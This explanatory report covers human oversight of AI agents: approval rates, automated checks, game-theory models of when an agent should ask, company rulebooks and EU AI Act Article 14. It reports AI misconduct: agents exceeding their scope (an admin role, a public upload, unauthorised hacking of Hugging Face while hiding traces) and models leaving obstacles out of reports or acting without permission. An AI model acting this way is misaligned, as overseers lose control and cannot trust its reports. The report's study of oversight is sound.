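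The agents could also propose lessons for later sessions, but only those she approved became permanent. File permissions and the design of the system kept the agents away from live data even when she wasn't watching. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies, none of which had access to the others' replies.

She had delegated the implementation and much of the review, but kept authority over what became permanent or entered production. This boundary depended more on a decision's consequences than on its level of planning. Writing a line of code and releasing it are both operational decisions, but she kept only the decision to release.

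The arrangement worked well for features she could try herself, but failed where she had to rely on software to monitor what was happening. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without producing a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so it would show 100% if 17 of 20 checks passed and the other three never ran.

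In the most serious incident, a monitor added as a supervisor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. The operator's approval protected the platform from bad code, but the monitor could act without her approval, so its authority also needed limits.

She responded by checking the tests themselves, telling the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had the fault a test was meant to catch recreated on purpose and confirmed that the test failed. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her collection of checks with four outside security references and found that it covered 69 of 84 items. That is a good result for someone without training, but a check can cover an item and still be unreliable, as the backup monitors were.

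The case cannot show that the operator's workflow reduced defects, because nobody built the same platform another way. She also designed the process she described. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code came from the same family of models, so they may have missed the same mistakes.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Most users of coding agents have no such elaborate process and decide how closely to supervise as they go. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that their choices differ with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

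Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the increase in interruptions as slight. Anthropic's later study found an average of ten actions per turn. At that rate, stopping the agent in 9% of turns means about one interruption per 110 actions. Some interruptions are not oversight. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

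The new and experienced users in these figures may also be different kinds of people. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. New users also had to approve every action unless they changed the settings.

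The agent itself often decides when a person gets involved. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

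In a sample of about a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions.

### Approvals that become routine

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. People may read plans more closely or find more in them to disagree with. A plan is also easier than a command to compare with what one wanted.

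Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a practice environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

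The results suggest that adding a person to the automated check would help little. People refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. If people had been as likely to catch the missed commands as any others, they would have caught about 16 of them. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to notice.

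Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what, which could have made them more careful. Real developers might do better than 13.6%, but the decline over a session probably also happens in real work, where people may answer hundreds of requests a day.

Many users had already given up the role of approving the agent's actions, though the approval screen still formally assigned it to them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything.

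### Lost skill and errors below the plan

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Like drivers who supervise automation, developers who no longer write code can lose skill and context, such as why the agent chose one design and what it had already tried.

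The volume of code makes careful checking even harder. Ferris and Bonilla cite a study in which one developer said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 300 lines an hour, reviewing 15,000 lines would take 50 hours. Mitchell and colleagues add that the user is trying to finish a job while overseeing it, so careful checking competes with the user's deadline.

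The most relevant evidence on skill comes from a study by Balepur and colleagues (2026), which Ferris and Bonilla summarise. Coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. When people later had to extend the code without the agent, they lost most of their advantage. This shows a loss of context more clearly than a loss of skill, because people may fail to understand unfamiliar code even if their programming ability hasn't declined. Much of the other evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns different uses of AI, such as writing essays.

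Knowledge of the task may matter more than coding skill. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, people in software jobs achieved a verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in about 26%. The gap was larger between users whom the classifier rated as novices at the task, who succeeded 15% of the time, and those rated intermediate or higher, who succeeded 28 to 33% of the time. An accountant who knows the rules for closing the books can notice a wrong total without reading the program. If the agent also takes over the accounting, the accountant could lose that knowledge too.

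Knowing the task does not help a reviewer catch an error that does not appear in the plan. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a cloud role that would have given full administrative control of the account. A plan to "set up billing access" would have looked fine to anyone approving it, because the mistake was in the choice of role. An automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

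In another case, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The person who asked for the upload had approved the goal but not this method.

### Reports that leave out obstacles

Someone who approves only the finished work depends on the agent's report of how it went. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in a system card (a safety report on a model) that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, the newer models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They did about as well as the older model on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests.

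Suppose a manager asks an agent for total sales over the past year, and the file for March is missing. If the agent adds up the other 11 months without mentioning the gap, the total will look believable, and the manager won't know about a problem they could correct in a minute. Reporting the missing file lets the manager decide what to do.

Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so the problem is at least partly fixable without a new model. But when a report mentions no problems, the person still cannot tell whether the work went smoothly or the agent left something out. An independent record of failed commands and missing files would help if someone or something checks it.

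OpenAI has treated a model's inaccurate reports of its own actions as a reason not to release it. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which the model sometimes continued without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had or had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

### When an agent should act or ask

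People wear out if an agent stops for every action, but they are left uninformed if it never stops. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses game theory to study when an agent should ask. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or check. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person checks. Overman and Bayati deliberately give the person no way to stop the agent at a step where it acts without asking, so that they can study what would give it reason to ask.

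Suppose a coding agent is about to run a command that has a 10% chance of deleting important data. In one of Overman and Bayati's simulations, an unsafe action costs 50 points, asking costs 0.1 and checking costs 0.1. With those costs, and a check that always prevents the deletion, the agent and the person share these expected scores:

| | Person trusts | Person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −5.0 | −5.1 |
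| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

With a 10% chance of deletion and a loss of 50 if it happens, acting unchecked has an expected loss of $0.1 \times 50 = 5$, compared with 0.2 for asking and checking. Asking and checking is better whenever the chance of deletion is above $0.2/50$, or 0.4%. For safer commands, the agent should act and the person should trust it.

Routine approval belongs in the lower left of the table. When the agent asks and the person clicks "yes" without looking, the question takes up their time without protecting them.

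In the upper left, the agent never asks and the person never checks. Either one would lower the score by changing alone, although they would gain 4.8 points by changing together. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever safety is achievable, there is a safe arrangement with as little oversight as possible, but other stable arrangements can also exist.

The value of asking also depends on how well the person checks. If the person caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, asking would raise the score only from −5.0 to about −4.5. If the chance of deletion were 1%, asking that person would score −0.63, worse than the −0.5 for acting without asking.

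Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives a condition under which greater autonomy is safe. Let $\Delta V_A$ and $\Delta V_H$ be the changes in the agent's and the person's expected scores if the agent acts instead of asking in some situation. The game must be a potential game, in which a single shared function tracks what each player gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. Then

$$\Delta V_H = \Delta V_A + \Delta U_H,$$

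where $\Delta U_H$ is any separate effect on the person of not having to answer. The theorem also needs what Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, that $\Delta U_H$ is never negative. In other words, the person must get no separate benefit from being asked. Under both conditions, if the agent gains by acting on its own, the person cannot lose.

When both parties receive the same score, as in the table, $\Delta U_H$ is zero and the theorem is trivially true. The difficulty is then to give the agent a score that includes everything the person cares about.

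The ask-burden assumption is also doubtful if Mitchell and colleagues are right about skill. A question that makes a developer look at the code may help them stay able to oversee it. Suppose the agent gains 0.1 by not asking, but the developer loses practice worth 0.3. Then $\Delta V_H = 0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$, so the agent's extra autonomy has harmed the developer.

Overman and Bayati tested the idea on 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools and the user's instructions leave something important open, such as whom to let through a smart lock. They trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human. On scenarios held back from training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human checked at almost the same rates. The two models thus escaped the trap in the table, but unlike people, they could not get bored. Training also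 penalised the models for mistakes at the risky steps, whereas developers often discover which steps were risky only afterwards.

### When a supervisor should take over

The Oversight Game concerns single steps. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) considers when a person should take over a whole project for a while and when to hand it back. It starts from the idea that an agent's errors come in clusters. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a script in the wrong place, although its search had already found the right place. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected code containing that step. Once a false claim is in the agent's working context, it can mislead the agent in later steps.

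Yan and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. With only one kind of error, a simplified version is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + (1-e)\sum_{t_i<t} A\,k(t-t_i).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the current rate of errors, $\mu$ is the rate without any recent errors, and $e$ is the person's checking effort, from 0 to 1. An error at time $t_i$ initially raises the rate by $A$, and $k$ falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes. If an agent normally makes one error an hour and each error initially adds two an hour to the rate, two errors in quick succession raise it to about five an hour. Checking with $e = 0.5$ lowers it to three.

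The supervisor weighs this risk against the human work required, the effort of checking and a penalty for each handover. The earlier model of switching control between a robot and its operator also included a handover penalty, but no memory of past errors. That memory may give a supervisor reason to keep checking after a cluster of errors, even once the project looks healthy again, and to hand back control after a quiet period. Claude Code follows a much simpler rule of this kind when it returns to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row.

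In simulations, a program that learned when to switch control between the person and the agent beat both fixed arrangements. When the agent started in control, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 when the agent kept control throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 when the person kept control throughout. The score combines project quality, costs and risk, so it has no everyday unit.

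The best amount of human control varied widely with the model's assumptions. When the agent started in control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time if each error had half the standard effect on later errors, 46% with the standard effect, and 74% with one and a half times that effect. A company would therefore need to know how strongly its own agent's errors lead to others, and how much checking helps, before it could use the model to decide how much control people should have.

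The evidence that errors cluster is tentative. Yan and colleagues found that knowing about earlier errors improved predictions of later ones in two collections of agent records. The test on one collection covered 78 coding sessions with only 52 errors, and the labels were provisional. A difficult task could also produce several errors without any of them causing another. In that case, correcting the first error would do less to prevent the next than the model assumes.

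The model also assumes that the supervisor sees errors promptly. If an agent leaves obstacles out of its reports, a troubled project seems to have few problems, and following the model would reduce supervision just when the project needs more. The supervisor also cannot use the model to stop an agent in an emergency, because it lets them control only how likely a handover is at any moment. Yan and colleagues leave immediate overrides to a separate mechanism.

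### Which designs have measured benefits

The evidence is strongest for the automated check. Besides the test with paid testers, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the check on synthetic cases designed to be difficult, and Anthropic's improvements reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%.

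A person still has to set an automated check's limits, and Anthropic recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to production systems. This is sensible for rare and important decisions, but the test with paid testers gives no direct evidence that people review such decisions well.

| Oversight design | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|
| Automated check of each action | Measured in a controlled test and in real use |
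| Instructions to report obstacles | Measured in the developer's own tests |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Less overreliance in an experiment on writing tasks |
| Approval of every action | Measured, but small and declining over a session |
| Watching the agent and interrupting it | Records of use, with no measure of harm prevented |
| Separate reviewing agent, and tests of the tests | One case, with no comparison |
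| Training an agent when to ask | Simulation, with a model in the human role |
| Taking over after clusters of errors | Simulation only |

Other designs are still proposals. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important points and screens that help overseers regain their sense of what the agent is doing. They want employers to train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them and keep their skills in use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes, as an untested rule of thumb, expanding an agent's powers only where evidence supports features such as bounded authority, failure detection and safe recovery. The healthcare operator's experience supports checking failure detection in particular, since her monitors sometimes missed failures.

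Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. Its test supports its doubts about approvals. The company would rather have people watch the agent and intervene when it matters. However, developers who have stopped reading permission requests may also have stopped watching the screen, and Anthropic has not published a comparable figure for how many dangerous commands people catch by watching.

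## Written rules on what an AI system may decide for itself

The healthcare operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study decided which of her coding agents' choices needed her approval. Many people who give an agent a job never make that decision, so the agent falls back on what its developer trained it to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published rules on which choices their own models should leave to people. A European Union law sets out what the people overseeing some AI systems must be able to do.

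OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In September 2025 it added a section on how far an agent may act on its own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training and has moved from rigid rules towards principles. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft and planned to revise it before using it from 2027.

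### Who decides what

| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution | Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The user, within OpenAI's and the developer's rules | The user, within Anthropic's and the operator's rules | The user, within Microsoft's and the operator's rules |
| Who may change the plan? | The agent, within a scope agreed with the user | The agent, within what people have authorised | The agent, within its authorised scope |
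| When must the model ask? | When the work needs new sub-goals or side effects | Above all before a destructive action | Before widening the task or its own access |
| May it object? | Yes, and it may refuse what OpenAI's rules forbid | Yes, and it may refuse work it finds seriously unethical | It may refuse harmful requests but not resist correction |
| What does it do when told to stop? | Stops, and shuts down its sub-agents and running costs | Stops, though it may say that it disagrees | Stops |

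The "developer" or "operator" is the business that builds a product on the model. All three companies put their own rules first, then the operator's, then the user's, though Anthropic treats the order as less strict than the others do. McKay, in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, calls OpenAI's version a "chain of command". For example, if an employer's booking tool excludes first-class tickets, an employee can't persuade the model to buy one. The order settles conflicts between two people's instructions, much as the rule adopted after Überlingen settled conflicts between instructions from a controller and from TCAS.

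In all three documents, people do the strategic planning and the model does most of the operational planning. The companies differ more on tactical planning. OpenAI wants the user and the agent to agree in advance on a scope, which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects and costs the user accepts, and when the agent must pause. "Run this business" gives an agent a wide scope, while "refactor this code" gives it a narrow one. Every scope must also end at a set time or when a measurable condition is met, and the agent then stops unless the user renews the scope.

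Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked, so Claude has to predict what they would say. On a long task, it should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making a choice that people can easily reverse.

Microsoft's limits are the strictest of the three. Under the draft, as Help Net Security summarises it, a model must not set its own goals, gain extra access, get round restrictions in its environment, hide traces of its actions from auditors, or keep working after its authorisation expires. Microsoft also plans to test whether a model refuses to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI*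 (2026). If asked to choose between two job offers and send the reply, a model that passed would leave the choice to the user. Users therefore could not delegate some strategic decisions, whereas most schemes for dividing authority let people delegate whatever they like.

### When the approved plan fails

Suppose the traveller from the earlier example approves a plan to book the 9.40 direct flight to Lisbon for 410 euros, lets the agent pay by card, and goes to bed. The flight sells out before the agent can book it. The only other direct flight costs 780 euros, above the 600-euro limit. The agent finds a daytime flight to Porto and a train from there to Lisbon for 520 euros in total, non-refundable, with two seats left. The new route is within every limit the traveller set, but the traveller never approved it.

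Under the Model Spec, whether the agent may buy the train tickets depends on the scope the traveller agreed to. If they had agreed to "get me to Lisbon for under 600 euros", the agent could reasonably buy them. If they had agreed to "book the 9.40 flight", the train journey would be a new sub-goal, so the agent should pause for approval.

Claude should message the traveller and do something useful while it waits, such as placing a free hold on the seats if the airline offers one. The purchase is harder to judge because it isn't destructive, but the traveller can't reverse it. Askell and colleagues also warn against reasoning that is too convenient when a task hits an obstacle, and they would much rather Claude report that it can't do the task as specified than bypass a safeguard.

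Microsoft's draft is the firmest on this question. A model should fail a task it cannot complete without breaking a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. If the traveller approved only the 9.40 flight, buying other tickets would widen the task, so the model should leave the trip unbooked. It could still suggest the Porto route for the traveller to consider in the morning.

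Waiting has a price too. If the Porto seats are certain to sell out overnight, the traveller will have to raise the budget and pay 780 euros. If the agent buys the 520-euro tickets and the traveller rejects the route, they will pay for both, or 1,300 euros. Let $p$ be the chance that the traveller would accept the Porto route. Buying has the lower expected cost if

$$520p + 1300(1-p) < 780, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

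An agent that had booked many trips for this traveller might be that confident, but a new one should not be. The traveller could have avoided the problem by adding "any daytime route under 600 euros is fine" to the request.

The three companies agree more closely if the agent's new approach needs extra access. Suppose the agent could still get a seat on the 9.40 flight by logging in to the employer's travel account with a password it found in the traveller's email, which the traveller gave it access to for another purpose. Even with the flight sold out, using the password would exceed the agreed scope under OpenAI's rules, bypass a safeguard under Anthropic's, and break the ban in Microsoft's draft on a model escalating its access.

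### Stopping partway through a task

An agent told to stop partway through a task may still have to decide whether to undo the steps it has finished. One of Microsoft's planned tests, described by InfoCom, checks whether a model stops a file transfer without reversing the finished steps on its own initiative. If an agent has moved 600 of 1,000 files, moving those 600 back would be another large operation that nobody requested. It could also overwrite changes that someone has since made to the originals.

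OpenAI requires an AI system to take some actions after a stop command, because a coding agent may have started other agents or rented a server that charges by the hour. The agent can shut those down and still leave finished work alone. Stopping is harder when the halfway point is itself dangerous. An agent that has removed an old password system but not yet installed the new one should probably not just freeze. It could report the gap at once and let a person choose between finishing and going back.

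EU law requires that a person be able to bring certain systems to a halt "in a safe state". For a robot arm holding a heavy part, that could mean lowering the part before stopping.

### What Article 14 requires

This requirement comes from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, mostly because of how people use them. An agent that books flights would not normally count, but the same agent would if an employer used it to screen job applicants. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. To the extent appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

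- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Tupolev's copilot questioned the descent but lacked the necessary authority.

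Article 14 leaves open how to divide planning from action. Suppose a recruitment agent receives 800 applications, scores them, rejects 600 and invites 40 applicants to interview. A manager could approve the scoring criteria beforehand, confirm each rejection, or monitor the process with the power to stop it. The law requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but does not specify which of these decisions the manager must make.

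The choice affects which mistakes the manager can catch. If the criteria unfairly penalise people who took time off to raise children, each rejection may look reasonable, so the manager would have to check the criteria or the overall pattern of rejections to find the problem. If the agent misreads one applicant's degree certificate, approving the criteria won't reveal the error. He and colleagues found the same difficulty with the missing currency sale.

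The word "output" also fits poorly when an agent can act. A manager can easily override a score, but an agent might turn the score into a rejection email within a second. The manager can apologise and reopen the application, but the applicant may already have accepted another job. An employer that wants managers to be able to reverse an output in practice would have to delay the emails, and the law does not set the length of the delay.

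Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing, migration and border work. In Baum and Laux's terms, this makes these people participants in the decision as well as overseers.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that requirements for human oversight could write vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control into law. They use "control" to mean preventing failures in advance or in real time, and "oversight" to mean mainly policy and review afterwards. By those definitions, the stop button in Article 14 is a means of control. A company that thinks of oversight as a monthly review of records might build a system that no one can interrupt.

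These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products already covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

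### Five roles for the user

A finer vocabulary would help an employer describe what the manager actually does. Kevin Feng, who also worked on the shared-plan editor Cocoa, proposed one with David McDonald and Amy Zhang in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to its user:

| User's role | How the user and the agent divide the work |
|---|---|
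| Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act, and pass work back and forth |
| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| Approver | The agent works alone, and asks when it gets stuck or before risky actions |
| Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch it and switch it off |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can still work for an operator who directs every step. They also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would state the highest level of autonomy a particular agent may have in a particular setting.

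In the Lisbon example, an approver would get a message about the sold-out flight, while an observer would wake up to find that the agent had bought a ticket to Porto. The scheme therefore makes the outcome easier to predict than a general promise of human oversight does. It is less exact about levels of planning. A traveller might want to be an observer while the agent compares fares, a consultant when it chooses a route and an operator when it pays, so a single label for the whole agent would leave out most of the arrangement.

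Of the five roles, only the collaborator's involves much shared control in the sense of the claim being tested, and the other four give the lead to one party. Feng, McDonald and Zhang do not measure whether collaborators have more conflicts with their agents than approvers or observers do.

### Command in place of control

Military planners also have a reason to settle in advance what a machine may decide for itself, because an enemy may jam the link between the machine and the person overseeing it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes that a person can watch a system and intervene. They propose that a commander set a mission's purpose and limits, and that the machine choose how to achieve that purpose. The idea comes from mission command, an approach dating back to the Prussian army that many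 Western armies use for people.

In a fictional example of how such rules might work, a soldier needs urgent surgery, but the threat of enemy missiles keeps aircraft from reaching the unit. The commander gives the job to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the slowest is well hidden, and the third runs partly under trees. The commander chooses the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

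Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3%. That is within the limit, so the vehicle only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to tell the commander, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

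In Hepworth and colleagues' summary, the commander decides what to do and why, and the machine decides how. But their commander also chose the route, which this report counts as a tactical decision. The commander's role among the five changed during the mission. It was close to consultant while the commander chose between the routes, approver once the detour exceeded 5%, and observer when the link failed, though the commander then had nothing to observe.

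The vehicle faced the same problem as the booking agent, but the rules for booking agents would work badly for it. Either pausing for approval, as the Model Spec requires outside the agreed scope, or abandoning the task could have killed the soldier. The decision was easy in this story because the detour added just over four minutes to a one-hour journey, against a limit of three. But the same reasoning about the commander's purpose might still have favoured the detour if it had added 70% to the journey or crossed open ground in view of the enemy. If a machine may exceed a limit whenever it can't reach anyone and the purpose seems to justify it, the commander can no longer use the limit to predict what the machine will do.

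Approval afterwards doesn't solve this, because the commander couldn't prevent what the vehicle had already done. It also leaves responsibility unclear. Hepworth and colleagues want people to remain accountable throughout, but if the soldier had died on the detour, the commander would have had to answer for the vehicle's decision to go beyond the order.

A better order would have covered the loss of the link. For example, it could have allowed a detour of up to 10% if the vehicle could not reach the commander, and required the vehicle to return to the last point with a signal if the detour was longer. The philosopher Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed similar "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients leave for their doctors. In these, people set bounds beforehand on what a machine may do in a range of situations.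 Hepworth's version gives the machine more room to interpret the commander's purpose, which helps when something unforeseen happens but makes the machine harder to predict.

### Whether models and organisations comply

None of these texts is evidence of how a model behaves. According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*, Microsoft calls its code a "north star" and accepts that written objectives alone cannot ensure a model follows them. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

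Some models have clearly broken such rules. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. Digital Trends adds that nobody had asked them to carry out the hack. Hacking another company without authorisation is far outside an agreed scope. The Anthropic case, in which an upload failed and Claude turned to a public site, is closer to the Lisbon example.

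Developers and journalists report such cases because they are serious or surprising, so the reports don't show how often models break the rules. Measuring that would require repeated tests in which the approved plan fails and the agent could take an unapproved action instead. As with the small studies of shared workspaces, a test with too few such situations could easily miss a rare failure. An agent that recognised the test might also behave better than it would in actual use.

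Microsoft's first set of evaluations covers 15 behaviours, which its researchers divide into smaller traits to score. InfoCom reports that the published examples are synthetic conversations produced by one of Microsoft's own models, MAI-Thinking-1. Such tests can show whether a model gives the right answer when someone describes a blocked plan, but they show much less about what it would do six hours into a job with the access it needs to get around the block.

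There will be no record of how organisations comply with Article 14 until its duties apply. Inspectors will then find it much easier to check for a stop button and a trained overseer than to check whether the overseer notices mistakes. Anthropic's paid testers could refuse each command but still let most of the dangerous ones through. Before relying on its recruitment managers to catch the agent's mistakes, an employer could test them by including some wrongly rejected applications among those they review and counting how many they restore.
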